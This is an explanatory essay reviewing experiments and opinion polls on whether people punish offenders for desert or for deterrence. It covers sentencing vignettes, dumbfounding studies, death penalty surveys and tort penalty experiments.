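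Hardly anyone asked about deterrence, but Rehren and Zisman suggest that this may be because its relevance takes more thought to see. It is easy to see why the seriousness of an arson matters to the sentence. To see why the general frequency of arson matters, one has to consider how potential arsonists would respond to this sentence. Even people who want to deter crime may therefore choose information whose relevance is easier to see.

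### Does more thought change what people look for?

The British experiment was designed mainly to test an explanation of intuitive retributivism. In 2008, Carlsmith and Darley proposed that two kinds of thinking produce our reactions to crime. A quick intuition calls for the deserved punishment, and slower deliberation occasionally overrides it to take account of future benefits. If that is right, people who think harder should ask less about desert and more about prevention. The proposal bears on whether retribution is a heuristic, since a rule that people apply without thinking should influence them less when they do think.

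Earlier studies offer some evidence that people punish more harshly when another task occupies them, and less harshly when researchers encourage them to consider the decision carefully. But Rehren and Zisman point out that those studies recorded only how much people punished. Careful thought might weaken a wish for retribution, a wish for deterrence or both, any of which would shorten the sentence.

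They therefore told some participants to think carefully before requesting each item. These participants scored 8.86 for desert, against 9.18 for those without the instruction. Incapacitation went from 5.57 to 5.88 and deterrence from 0.25 to 0.26. None of the differences was statistically significant. People who naturally took longer over their choices did not ask for a different kind of information either.

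This is weak evidence against the two-process explanation. The instruction to deliberate, which came with a list of questions, raised the average time per choice from 27.6 seconds to only 31.6. The researchers also excluded 218 of their 560 participants for failing an attention check, which left fewer people than planned, though including everyone did not change the results. The experiment gives no reason to believe that retribution is a snap judgement, but it did not test whether retribution would survive if people learned how punishment works and thought it over seriously.

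### The 2022 replications

In *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022) retested intuitive retributivism with vignettes fairly close to those from 2002, but replaced corporate crime with everyday offences in a social setting. They asked 308 British adults how much the offender should be punished. As expected, the average was higher when he had done severe damage (5.28 out of 7) than when the damage was slight (4.35). The effect was much weaker than in the original study, accounting for 8 per cent of the variation instead of 26.

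Molho and colleagues also varied how many other guests would see the punishment, since someone who punishes to deter should want an audience. This made no difference, but participants who were supposed to expect a large audience rated the punishment as no more visible than the others did (3.29 against 3.49). They couldn't respond to a difference they hadn't noticed, so the result doesn't support the "strong version" of intuitive retributivism, on which only desert matters. The researchers present it as support in their abstract, but say in the paper that the visibility ratings cast doubt on their conclusion about deterrence.

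The study adds a wider range of punishments. The researchers asked participants not only what the offender deserved but also whether they would confront him, for instance by insulting him to his face, or go behind his back by gossiping about him or excluding him. The researchers had expected gossip to depend less on how bad the offence was, because nobody can control how far a rumour will spread, which makes it hard to give someone exactly what he deserves. But people were readier both to confront and to gossip when the damage was greater, and they preferred gossip whether the damage was large or small.

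De Cristofaro and Giacomantonio (2022) studied tax evasion in Italy and varied whether the evasion was intentional and how hard it was to detect. According to *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* (2022), the editorial that introduced the journal issue, intention affected punishments more than difficulty of detection did. Intention had the largest effect among participants least inclined to defend the existing economic system, and those who defended it strongly were more lenient in general.

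The editorial also pools the results of the issue's papers, except for one whose design did not yield a usable figure. The overall effect favours intuitive retributivism. The editors call it small to medium, and note that it is larger than the average correlation in social psychology research, .21. Individual results ranged from almost no effect in a study of nine-year-olds to a very large one in Rehren and Zisman's experiment. The editors suspect that Rehren and Zisman's effect looks so large partly because participants had to choose between the aims, so every question about desert meant one fewer about prevention.

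The pooled figure combines sentencing vignettes, games played for money and questionnaires, each of which compares desert with prevention in its own way. All the samples came from rich Western countries. The figure therefore isn't a good measure of how retributive people are. Pooling also doesn't remove a confound that many of the studies share. If either motive can make people respond to a graver harm, averaging several studies of graver harms gives a more precise estimate that is just as ambiguous.

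### When the story is about something else

A vignette about a crime usually focuses on the crime itself, which may tilt people towards desert. Twardawski and colleagues tested this with a story about a burglar who took up to $3,000 and hurt nobody. Every version opened with the same paragraph about the crime, the burglar and the neighbourhood. Participants then read a second paragraph with more detail about one of the three, either that the burglar had used a crowbar to get in through a basement window, that he had committed only smaller crimes before, or that residents had begun to doubt that they were safe.

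Instead of a prison term, participants considered three possible reactions to the burglary. The researchers had chosen these by pretesting, so that one mainly served retribution, another mainly kept this burglar from reoffending, and the third mainly discouraged other people. In the second of two experiments, 366 people read all three versions and rated how appropriate each reaction was on a scale from 1 to 7:

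| Reaction | Story about the crime | Story about the burglar | Story about the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retributive | 4.45 | 3.54 | 3.82 |
| Prevents this burglar from reoffending | 4.38 | 5.06 | 4.57 |
| Discourages others | 3.72 | 3.22 | 4.24 |

People favoured each reaction most in the story that suited it. The first experiment, in which 291 people each read one version and chose a single reaction, showed the same pattern, but only the link between the neighbourhood and discouraging others was statistically significant. People in the second experiment read three versions of one burglary in a row, which may also have helped them guess what the researchers were looking for.

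Twardawski and colleagues conclude that people will pursue prevention if the relevant information catches their attention, and fall back on retribution if it doesn't. They suspect it would be much harder to draw people's attention away from a crime as grave as rape or murder. But attention cannot be the whole explanation of the earlier findings, because noticing a fact has little effect on people who don't see how it bears on the sentence. The Princeton students knew that the crime was hard to detect and would be widely reported, and said so when asked, but they sentenced as though they didn't know.

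The popularity of prevention in this study is harder to reconcile with intuitive retributivism. Averaged over the three stories, stopping the burglar from reoffending scored 4.67 and retribution scored 3.94. The researchers attributed this to details of the case that made the burglary seem to result from temporary circumstances rather than the man's character. The form of the question may also matter. Participants in this study could choose a reaction designed to prevent crime, whereas the Princeton students could only choose more or less punishment. People can't use a scale of prison terms to show that they would rather reform a burglar than make him suffer.

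## The reasons people give and the sentences they choose

When researchers ask people what punishment is for, most agree with every reason offered. Carlsmith and colleagues point out that every reason sounds respectable, and the question doesn't force a choice. The editorial *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* adds that people who strongly endorse one motive tend to endorse the others too, which suggests that they have trouble telling the motives apart. Stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to motives on their own, but they are more informative when the same people also sentence offenders.

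### Preventing theft or catching the thief

Carlsmith and colleagues made this comparison in the third study of their 2002 paper. They wondered whether people who want to deter crime might be unable to express this through the length of a prison term, so they gave 351 Princeton students another way to do it. The students read about a company that had discovered an embezzlement but not the embezzler. The money was going either to underpaid factory workers overseas or to an offshore gambling account, and this kind of theft was either easy or difficult to detect. The students first said how much the company should spend on catching the thief and how much on preventing similar crimes, on 7-point scales where 4 meant a normal amount. Then they learned of the thief's capture and recommended a sentence. The averages were:

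| | Money for workers, easy to detect | Money for workers, hard to detect | Money for gambling, easy to detect | Money for gambling, hard to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on catching the thief | 4.09 | 3.40 | 4.93 | 4.52 |
| Spending on prevention | 5.43 | 5.24 | 5.73 | 5.66 |
| Recommended sentence | 5.42 | 5.17 | 6.70 | 6.78 |

Overall, prevention averaged 5.5 and catching the thief 4.2. But the sentences depended on what the thief deserved, rising from 5.3 for the thief who helped the workers to 6.7 for the gambler, while the difficulty of detection did not reliably affect them. Carlsmith and colleagues conclude that how people punish doesn't match what they say about punishment. Their abstract contrasts the sentences with the students' "strongly stated preferences for deterrence".

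That phrase depends on the spending question, which doesn't separate the two aims very well. A company that wants to prevent embezzlement will probably tighten its accounting, and a retributivist can support that too. Catching the thief, which the researchers treat as the retributive option, is also half of the deterrence formula. The students' answers show that they wanted less embezzlement, but not that they thought punishment should be the way to get it.

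When the researchers described the two philosophies and asked the students how strongly they supported each, they rated desert slightly higher than deterrence, at 5.4 against 4.7. This small preference matched the students' sentences, but it does not explain why deterrence, which they also rated well above the midpoint of the scale, had no visible influence on those sentences.

Students' stated philosophy may have slightly influenced the sentences some of them chose. The researchers identified the 29 per cent of students who leaned clearly towards deterrence and the 24 per cent who leaned clearly towards desert. Each group responded somewhat more to the facts that mattered to its philosophy. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither of its two components was on its own. The result is therefore fragile, though it is some evidence that people's stated views affect how they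 punish.

### Rules that people like until they see them applied

In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) looked for the same mismatch outside the university, in two samples he describes as nationally representative. In the first study, 133 people assigned punishments and explained why. They punished in line with retribution, but their explanations did not correlate with how retributively they had punished.

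The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. If nearly everyone sentences by desert, people differ little in how they sentence, so their explanations have little to predict. With 133 participants, a modest correlation would also be easy to miss.

In the second study, 125 people judged rules as well as cases. One rule was a zero-tolerance policy on drugs in schools. Any violation meant immediate expulsion, whatever the drug or amount, to "send a clear message". An alternative policy matched the punishment to the offence, so a pupil with a marijuana pipe might be suspended, while a dealer would be expelled. People thought that rules designed to deter were fair in the abstract, but often rejected them when they saw how the rules affected particular offenders. *Zero tolerance*, an article in the school newspaper Silver Chips Online, reports that 88 per cent of supporters changed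 their minds, though the figure is second-hand.

Carlsmith takes this as evidence that people do not know their own motives and therefore support laws they will later find unjust. But someone who cared only about deterrence might also have second thoughts about zero tolerance. By Stigler's reasoning about marginal deterrence, a pupil who already faces expulsion for owning a pipe has no further punishment to fear for selling drugs. In a footnote, Carlsmith argues that a believer in deterrence needn't worry about overpunishing minor offences, because the threat will stop anyone from committing them. He mentions Draco, the Athenian lawgiver who decreed death for almost every crime and perhaps imagined that he would never have to carry out the sentence. Yet whenever a pupil faces expulsion, the threat has failed. Some people may have changed their minds because they had expected the rule to work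 better, or because they hadn't pictured who would break it.

The direction of the change is still informative. When the general rule conflicted with their judgment of an individual case, people often gave up the rule. They could instead have regretted the pupil's expulsion but decided that deterrence justified it.

### When the reasons run out

In *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2012) gave 47 participants a description of a crime in which punishment would do almost none of the good people usually expect of it. The participants recommended a punishment and then had to defend it, while the experimenter challenged their reasons one by one. For example, if they said it would prevent further crimes, the experimenter reminded them that in this case it wouldn't. Most still recommended punishment, even though they admitted that no such benefit applied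 and couldn't think of another reason.

Psychologists call this dumbfounding. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that reactions to crime are "shaped more by heuristic than rational processes". However, people also run out of reasons when they reach something they want for its own sake. If someone kept asking Yudkowsky's penicillin-giver why he wanted his sister to live, and ruled out each benefit he mentioned, he would soon run out of answers, but nobody would conclude that he was following a rule of thumb. We would expect dumbfounding whether people were using a heuristic or acting on a terminal value. If these people wanted retribution, though, it is odd that so many failed to give the obvious answer, that the offender deserved it. Perhaps they thought this was too obvious to count as a reason, or the interview had led them to think that only benefits would count.

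The experiment itself also has problems. Rehren and Zisman point out that it was small and exploratory, and that some participants were not dumbfounded. They add that it resembles a much-criticised study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, in which people condemned harmless violations of taboos without being able to say why. In the best-known of Haidt's stories, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, secretly have sex once, using contraception. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* argues that many readers don't believe that nobody could come to harm, so they have a good reason for condemning the siblings, but the interviewer refuses to accept it. Aharoni and Fridlund's participants may likewise have thought that punishment would do some good, and stopped saying so because the experimenter kept contradicting them.

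### Not knowing the motive, or not admitting it

Carlsmith and colleagues attribute the gap between the reasons people give and the sentences they choose to poor insight into their own motives. They rely on *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often unaware of what caused their decisions and settle afterwards on a reason that sounds plausible. A juror may add two years to a fraudster's sentence because she is furious with him, then sincerely say that the extra time will discourage others, since she has heard people give that kind of reason.

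But she may know that she wants him to suffer and prefer not to say so. Carlsmith was aware of this problem. He wrote "deservingness" in his surveys because "retribution" has negative connotations, although he used "retribution" in the article.

Fincher and Tetlock (2015), in *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity*, tested whether people act on a wish to punish that they would rather not admit. They asked 300 people recruited online to play a judge choosing between two prisons. For instance, one prison was cheap but had a poor record on escapes, while the other was expensive for taxpayers. Earlier tests had shown that people found the two about equally undesirable. For half the participants, the first prison was also violent, and for the other half, the second was.

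A single participant who chose the violent prison could say that he wanted to save public money, and nobody could prove him wrong. But someone trying to save money should choose the cheaper prison whether or not it is the violent one. Fincher and Tetlock therefore switched the violence from one prison to the other. They found that, for the worst offenders, such as murderous paedophiles, participants as a group were choosing violence and finding respectable reasons for it afterwards. In two further studies, a subtle hint that someone might be checking their decisions suppressed this.

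Poor insight alone doesn't explain why people would stop when they may be watched. They seem to have had at least some idea of what they were doing, although the hint might also have made them consider the options more carefully. But they were concealing a wish for violence beyond anything a court may order, which doesn't show that people are embarrassed to want an embezzler to serve the sentence he deserves.

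Fousiani and van Prooijen (2022), in *Punishment Reactions to Powerful Suspects*, found no sign of such embarrassment. In an anonymous survey, 326 British adults read about Harry Smith, whom a large governmental organisation accused of embezzling from it. The evidence against him was mixed. Some read that he was a powerful manager, others that he was a bookkeeper with little power, and the rest learned nothing about his position. Participants endorsed retribution as a motive for punishing him more than they endorsed prevention or restoration (getting the offender to see the harm he has done and repair it). They endorsed prevention more strongly when Smith was the manager than when he was the bookkeeper. The researchers had expected this difference to arise because people thought a powerful man was more likely to be guilty or to reoffend, but neither belief explained it.

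The preference for retribution was surprisingly large, since earlier studies that asked people directly had found smaller differences between the motives. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* includes the speculation that people may think more about retribution when guilt is uncertain. That would be odd, because someone who may be innocent may deserve no punishment. Still, these people were willing to say that they wanted retribution, as were the Princeton students who rated desert above deterrence, so a general reluctance to admit the motive can't explain much of the gap. Reluctance may matter more where the motive looks like personal spite. In an experiment with real money, for example, Crockett and colleagues found that how players punished matched their reported desire to deter but not their reported desire for retribution.

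### Deterrence for the institution, desert for the sentence

People who endorse deterrence but sentence by desert may have a consistent view, though both of these explanations assume that they are wrong about themselves or hiding something. Their view could rest on the distinction that Bedau and Kelly draw between the practice of punishment and a particular act of it. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the American philosopher John Rawls illustrated this distinction with a son who asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says it protects good people from bad ones. A few years later, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly distinguished the general aim that justifies punishment from the principles that govern who is punished and how severely. He thought the aim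 could be to reduce crime, while fairness required courts to punish only people who had broken the law and limited how severely they could do so.

Rawls also explained why someone who cares only about consequences might want judges to punish according to desert. If officials could punish an innocent man whenever they thought it would do some good, nobody would be safe from them, so judging by desert could make society safer and less fearful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that combine the two approaches as attempts to break the impasse between them. These theories have been criticised in turn, as the encyclopedia notes, but people can still hold them.

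Carlsmith and colleagues offer a psychological version of this division of labour, which they say they have not demonstrated. Someone who is thinking about insider trading in general, and is told that it is common and hard to detect, may find it obvious that the penalty should go up. When considering one particular insider trader, the same person thinks about what the trader deserves. This version is less flattering than the philosophers', because Rawls and Hart gave reasons for the division, whereas here people may just be responding to whichever question they are considering, without noticing that their answers conflict.

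The Princeton sentences fit the psychological version better. A judge who follows Rawls applies penalties that the legislature has already set, perhaps with detection rates in mind. The students had to choose a sentence from scratch, so they were doing the legislature's job as well as the judge's. People's change of mind about zero tolerance also looks more like a conflict they hadn't noticed than a considered division of labour. Desert also influences some judgements about general rules. In *Punishment after Life*, people who favoured allowing consecutive life sentences were less satisfied than opponents were with giving serious offenders only one, although a second cannot keep anyone in prison after death.

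### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If people misstate their motives for punishing because they lack insight into them, they should explain their own sentences no better than strangers could guess the explanation. An experimenter could ask one group to sentence an offender and say which facts affected their decision, and ask another group which facts would affect a typical person's sentence. If both groups gave the same mistaken answers, the punishers would probably be relying on a shared theory of punishment rather than knowledge of what had influenced them. Poor insight would also mean that anonymity should make little difference to their answers. If people know their motive and are hiding it, they should give more retributive reasons when nobody can identify them or when they are asked what other people want.

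Researchers could test for a consistent two-level view by asking the same people to set penalties for whole classes of crime and then to sentence individuals. People who hold such a view should consider the chance of detection in the first task, ignore it in the second, and stand by both answers when they see them side by side. People who gave different answers without holding such a view should want to revise one of them.

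The sentences people choose for individual crimes can't show whether they value giving offenders what they deserve as an end or only as a rule that makes society safer. Surveys on the death penalty provide better evidence, because supporters say whether they would keep the punishment if it deterred no one.

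## Support for the death penalty when it is assumed not to deter

Pollsters usually ask people whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and sometimes ask supporters why. A few have also asked them whether they would still favour it if it prevented murder no better than prison does. Supporters then have to suppose that the practice as a whole, not just one execution, has no extra deterrent effect, so those who favoured it only as a deterrent no longer have a reason to prefer it to prison.

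### Asking supporters to suppose it fails

In 1973 the Harris polling firm asked Americans to suppose it had been proved to their satisfaction that executions were no better than long prison sentences at keeping other people from committing murder. Neil Vidmar and Phoebe Ellsworth pointed out in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1974 that many supporters of the death penalty would keep it anyway. Ellsworth and Lee Ross then put similar questions to 500 adults in four towns and cities around San Francisco. They found that 58.8 per cent favoured capital punishment, 30.8 per cent opposed it and the rest were undecided, almost exactly the national figures of the year before. Most of the supporters said they would still favour it if it deterred no better than life imprisonment, according to the results Ellsworth and Ross published in 1983.

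Gallup asked a national sample much the same question in the mid-1980s. Support fell from about seven in ten to about half when respondents were asked to assume that the death penalty does not deter, so roughly 70 per cent of supporters still favoured it. The other 30 per cent had at least made their support depend on deterrence, though they may also have wanted murderers to get what they deserved.

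Tyler and Weber (1982), in *Support for the Death Penalty*, avoided the hypothetical question. They reasoned that if people favour executions to be safer, support should depend on how much crime worries or has affected them. In their survey, these factors had only a small influence on support, while broader political and social attitudes had a much larger one. Tyler and Weber concluded that favouring the death penalty is part of a general ideology.

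This counts against a simple instrumental explanation, but fear of crime is an indirect measure of the wish to deter, since people who have never worried about being murdered can still want fewer murders. An ideology is also different from a belief in desert. Some people may favour executions mainly because people like them do, and a question about deterrence would not change their support either.

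### How the stated reasons changed

Between 1985 and 1991, Americans' support for the death penalty rose while their belief that it deters murder declined. If support rested on deterrence, it should have fallen too. Radelet and Akers (1996), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, cite Gallup polls in which support rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 76 per cent in 1991 and 80 per cent in 1994. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the death penalty deters murder fell from 62 per cent in 1985 to 51 per cent in 1991. Ellsworth, who had studied these trends with the law professor Samuel Gross, noted the divergence in the University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995). She said that retribution was by far the most common reason people gave, and that they mentioned deterrence less often than ten years earlier.

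The divergence did not last. By 2006, when Gallup found that only 34 per cent believed in deterrence, support had also fallen, to about two thirds. Some people may have stopped supporting the death penalty because they no longer believed it deterred crime. But support and belief can also change for unrelated reasons. Gross and Ellsworth (1994), in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, describe a period of rising crime in which politicians kept promising to "get tough on crime", which could have raised support whatever people thought about deterrence.

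Most of the shift in stated reasons had already happened by 1991. Carroll, in *Americans and the Death Penalty*, reports what supporters told Gallup when they could explain themselves in their own words. The most common answers were as follows, in percentages of supporters:

| Reason | 1991 | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eye for an eye; it fits the crime | 40 | 40 | 48 | 37 |
| They deserve it | 5 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
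| It saves the cost of prison | 12 | 12 | 20 | 11 |
| It deters others or sets an example | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| It stops them from doing it again | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Supporters of the death penalty cited deterrence as a reason no more often than saving money. Few opponents said they opposed the penalty because it fails to deter. In 1991, 7 per cent gave that reason, and in 2011, when the Pew Research Center repeated the question, 3 per cent did.

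The change may partly reflect what people felt able to say. When the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in 1972, Justice Thurgood Marshall equated retribution with vengeance and called it incompatible with civilised conduct. Vidmar and Miller (1980), in *Socialpsychological Processes Underlying Attitudes Toward Legal Punishment*, describe how "just deserts" then came back into favour among writers on punishment. A supporter who thought murderers deserved to die might have cited deterrence in 1970 and given his real reason twenty years later. Alternatively, he might have believed in deterrence, lost that belief, and adopted desert as a newly respectable reason for a view he already held. Desert was his motive all along only in the first case, and the polls can't distinguish the two.

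### Support without belief in deterrence

Asking people what they actually believe avoids some of the problems with hypothetical questions. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 American adults, most of them online. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 66 per cent favoured the death penalty and 32 per cent opposed it. Only 39 per cent said it deters serious crime, while 59 per cent said it doesn't.

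According to Oliphant and Cerda's *Appendix* (2026), 50 per cent of supporters said that the death penalty deters, and 90 per cent called it morally justified for a crime like murder. So about half of supporters, or a third of all adults, favoured the death penalty without claiming that it deters. Their support was not hypothetical, since they already doubted that it deters.

Differences between age groups also fit poorly with deterrence as the main motive. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to say that the death penalty deters (46 per cent compared with 37 per cent), but less likely to favour it (59 per cent compared with 67 per cent).

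Estimates of total support vary. In October 2026 Gallup found 49 per cent in favour and 45 per cent opposed, according to Angelus News' *Poll*. Support was down from 52 per cent a year earlier, and supporters were not a majority for the first time since 1971. Gallup began interviewing the day after a failed execution in Tennessee, which may have reduced support, but the survey method probably explains more of the gap between Gallup's and Pew's estimates. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, the Greek news site iefimerida reported in *ΗΠΑ*. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys side by side in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, Oliphant and Cerda note. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they want someone executed. If so, some may also give an interviewer a milder reason than the one they hold.

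### Other things an execution might achieve

People who assume the death penalty doesn't deter murder can still have practical reasons to support it. An executed murderer can't kill again. His death may comfort the victim's family, or spare taxpayers the cost of his imprisonment. Vidmar and Miller add that people may expect punishment to keep the victim's side from taking revenge, and to reassure those who resisted temptation that they were right to.

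Such reasons matter more than their small numbers suggest. If executions deter exactly as well as prison, a person who cares only about deterrence should be indifferent between them, so any slight preference, even for saving money, could decide his answer. So could the wish not to contradict what he just told the interviewer.

Offering people life imprisonment without parole as an alternative partly tests whether they support the death penalty because it incapacitates murderers, since both punishments keep the murderer away from the public. Carroll reports that in 2004 an average of 68 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty when Gallup asked about it alone. When Gallup offered life imprisonment "with absolutely no possibility of parole" as the alternative, 50 per cent chose death and 46 per cent life. The sociologist William Bowers argued from similar results in *Capital Punishment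 and Contemporary Values* (1993) that people who say they favour executions really want a harsh and meaningful punishment, and don't particularly need it to be death. If he is right, they may still be retributivists who think a lifetime in prison is enough.

Other answers in the same polls suggest that incapacitation is unlikely to explain most of the remaining support. In 2002, 68 per cent of Americans favoured the death penalty for women who commit murder, but only 26 per cent favoured it for juveniles and 19 per cent for the mentally ill. A mentally ill murderer can be as dangerous as any other, so people who wanted executions for protection would have little reason to spare him, while people who think he is less to blame would have one. People who want executions to deter might also spare him, believing that the threat means little to someone who is seriously ill, though that reasoning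 applies less well to a seventeen-year-old.

Concern for the victim's family is harder to dismiss as a motive. Only 1 or 2 per cent of American supporters mentioned families when Gallup asked for reasons in 2001 and 2003, but they had to think of the answer themselves. Japan's Cabinet Office gives people a list and lets them choose as many reasons as they like. In its 2019 survey, about 81 per cent of respondents called the death penalty unavoidable. Of these, about 57 per cent said that abolition would leave the feelings of victims and their families unsatisfied, and 54 per cent that people should pay for heinous crimes with their lives. Many also chose preventive reasons: 47 per cent thought that such offenders might kill again if they lived, and 46 per cent that heinous crime would increase without the penalty. Some of the contrast with America may be cultural, but part of it surely comes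 from the list, since Americans who gave one reason unprompted may have had others.

### Whether people accept the premise

A supporter can also say they would still favour the death penalty if it did not deter, while continuing to think that it does. Vidmar and Miller suggest that the belief that punishment keeps people obedient may be a cultural truism, which most people accept without ever having argued for it. Asking people in a poll to suppose otherwise is unlikely to change that belief.

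Views on the death penalty are hard to change, even with evidence about deterrence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 Stanford students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, two studies they had invented. One appeared to show that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. Students on each side found the study they agreed with more convincing, and said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly.

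In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that studies of capital punishment did not show whether it lowers the murder rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged, and advised against using those studies to decide policy. Respondents who are asked to assume that executions don't deter can therefore reject that assumption without denying an established fact, and those who still support executions might reasonably be giving deterrence the benefit of the doubt.

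This also affects the Pew figures, though less than the hypothetical ones. A person who has to choose between "does deter" and "does not deter" may pick the second because she thinks the effect is small or unproven. She could still support the death penalty solely as a deterrent if she thinks there is even a slight chance that an execution saves an innocent life and she cares little about what happens to murderers.

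Either answer is also easy to give, since neither changes any law. Supporters can sound firm by saying they would still favour the penalty, or open to evidence by saying they would change their minds. They may misjudge their own motives in either direction. The Gallup results therefore do not prove that the 30 per cent of supporters who said they would give up the penalty are motivated by deterrence, or that the 70 per cent who would keep it are motivated by retribution.

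### The share that desert can explain

Answers to the hypothetical questions suggest that support for the death penalty doesn't depend on deterrence for up to 70 per cent of American supporters. The figure is nearer 50 per cent in Pew's questions about actual beliefs. Both groups include people who favour executions for some other practical reason. In the 2003 Gallup poll, by Carroll's count, 57 per cent of supporters mentioned the punishment fitting the crime, fairness or justice, which is about as close as an open question comes to measuring desert as a motive.

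The Pew figures also imply that at least about 40 per cent of supporters think the death penalty morally justified without saying that it deters, since 90 per cent think it justified and 50 per cent don't say that it deters (90 + 50 − 100). "Morally justified" is a looser idea than "deserved", since a person can think an execution justified because it protects other prisoners and guards. A reasonable estimate is that desert accounts for about half of the support, with a wide margin on either side. No pollster seems to have narrowed that margin by asking whether people would still want a murderer executed if this did nothing for deterrence, public safety, the budget or the victim's family.

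That half consists of people for whom desert is enough to justify the death penalty. Many of the others may also want murderers to get what they deserve, and so may some opponents of the death penalty. In 2003, 5 per cent of opponents told Gallup that murderers should live so that they would suffer longer or have to think about what they had done. In 2011, 10 per cent of opponents told the Pew Research Center that a murderer needs to pay for the crime or that a life sentence suits it better.

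## Punishing when the consequences are useless or harmful

Many supporters of the death penalty would keep it even if it saved no lives. In the early 1990s the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people about a penalty that would be harder to defend because it would make the public less safe.

### A penalty that takes a good product off the market

In one case from *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law* (Baron and Ritov, 1993), students, retired judges, economists and others decided how large a penalty a company should pay after its vaccine or birth control pill harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce safe products. In another, it would make the company more likely to stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Someone who punishes to prevent injuries should want a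 high penalty in the first version and a low one, or none, in the second. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both.

In another case, the size of the penalty could not affect anyone's future behaviour, because the company had insurance and was about to go out of business, and the penalty would stay secret. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, describe the result as "no reduction in penalty". Baron and Ritov write a little more cautiously in their own summary that deterrent effects generally did not influence the penalties people chose.

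Schkade and colleagues report that Baron and two other researchers got similar answers about hazardous waste. Most participants, who included judges and legislators, chose the same penalty whether it would make companies more careful or make them give up a beneficial product. They also wanted companies to clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, rather than spend the same amount cleaning up far more dangerous waste left by a defunct company.

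A retributivist has no reason to lower a penalty merely because it is useless. But people who valued patients' safety as well as desert had a reason to lower one that left patients with a worse vaccine. They should have reduced it at least a little, yet most participants didn't. Perhaps they thought, like Kant, that no benefit could justify letting the company off. Or they may never have weighed the penalty against its consequences, or not have believed what the researchers told them.

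People also set higher penalties when the money went to the victim than when it went to the government. Neither desert nor deterrence explains this difference, because the company loses the same amount either way. Part of what looks like a desire to punish may have been a desire to help the victim.

### Jurors, law students and the odds of getting caught

The two later sets of experiments concern the chance of detection. Under the expected-penalty formula, the penalty should rise as that chance falls. Schkade and colleagues had 699 people from Phoenix, Arizona, all eligible for jury service, act as jurors in three invented lawsuits. In one, a five-year-old had swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills. The bottle was labeled as having a childproof cap, but the manufacturer had knowingly ignored the federal rules for using that label. In each case another jury had already awarded the victim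 $200,000 in compensation, and the participants decided how much more the company should pay, as punishment and to deter it and others. They also read that companies end up paying in only 1 in 100, 1 in 10, or 1 in 5 such cases.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who apply economics to law, had proposed instructing real jurors to use such odds. On their rule, a company that has to pay in only half of cases should pay twice the compensation, and one that always has to pay should owe no punitive damages at all. With compensation of $200,000, the rule gives the figures in the middle column:

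| Chance that the company has to pay | Punitive damages under the rule | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $0.89 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $0.97 million |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1.01 million |

The awards hardly changed, and the slight trend, which could easily be chance, went in the opposite direction from the rule. Dollar awards are a noisy measure. *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agree about how severely a company should be punished but differ wildly over the sum. Still, under the rule, awards in the first row should be about 25 times as large as in the last, and noise would not hide a difference that large among 699 people.

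Like the Princeton students who ignored the chance of detection, these jurors may not have known how to take it into account. The second study therefore questioned people who did know, 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, where the required first-year courses cover the theory of optimal deterrence. The students first imagined that they ran the federal tax agency, which had fewer agents per person in Utah than in California and could not send more. A deputy recommended higher penalties in Utah to make up for the shortage. The students also read about a judge who cancelled $300,000 in punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer. The judge reasoned that the injured worker was certain to claim his $50,000 in compensation, so deterrence required nothing more. Of the students, 75 per cent disagreed with the tax policy and about 85 per cent with the judge.

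These students knew the argument for deterrence, so ignorance doesn't explain why they rejected its conclusions. But someone who wanted to deter wrongdoing could have rejected them too. The judge's reasoning works only if $50,000 covers the full cost of a severe injury, and the employer in the story had neglected the most obvious precautions even though he could expect to pay compensation. A student might reasonably conclude that compensation alone was failing to deter him. The researchers concede that the students may have objected to the tax policy because it treated Utah and California differently, and might have accepted a higher penalty nationwide. Some may also have disliked the tax agency.

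Baron and Ritov (2009), in *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment*, returned to the subject with nine experiments, eight of them online and one a questionnaire for Israeli judges. They found almost no sign that people considered the chance of detection when cases that differed in it were presented separately, but a substantial minority did when the cases were side by side. In one experiment, asking about deterrent effects increased the number. Some participants thought it unfair to consider the chance of detection, but more thought it was relevant because of the need to deter. Baron and Ritov therefore attribute the earlier results partly to what they call the isolation effect, in which people don't think much about secondary effects, and not entirely to a commitment to just deserts.

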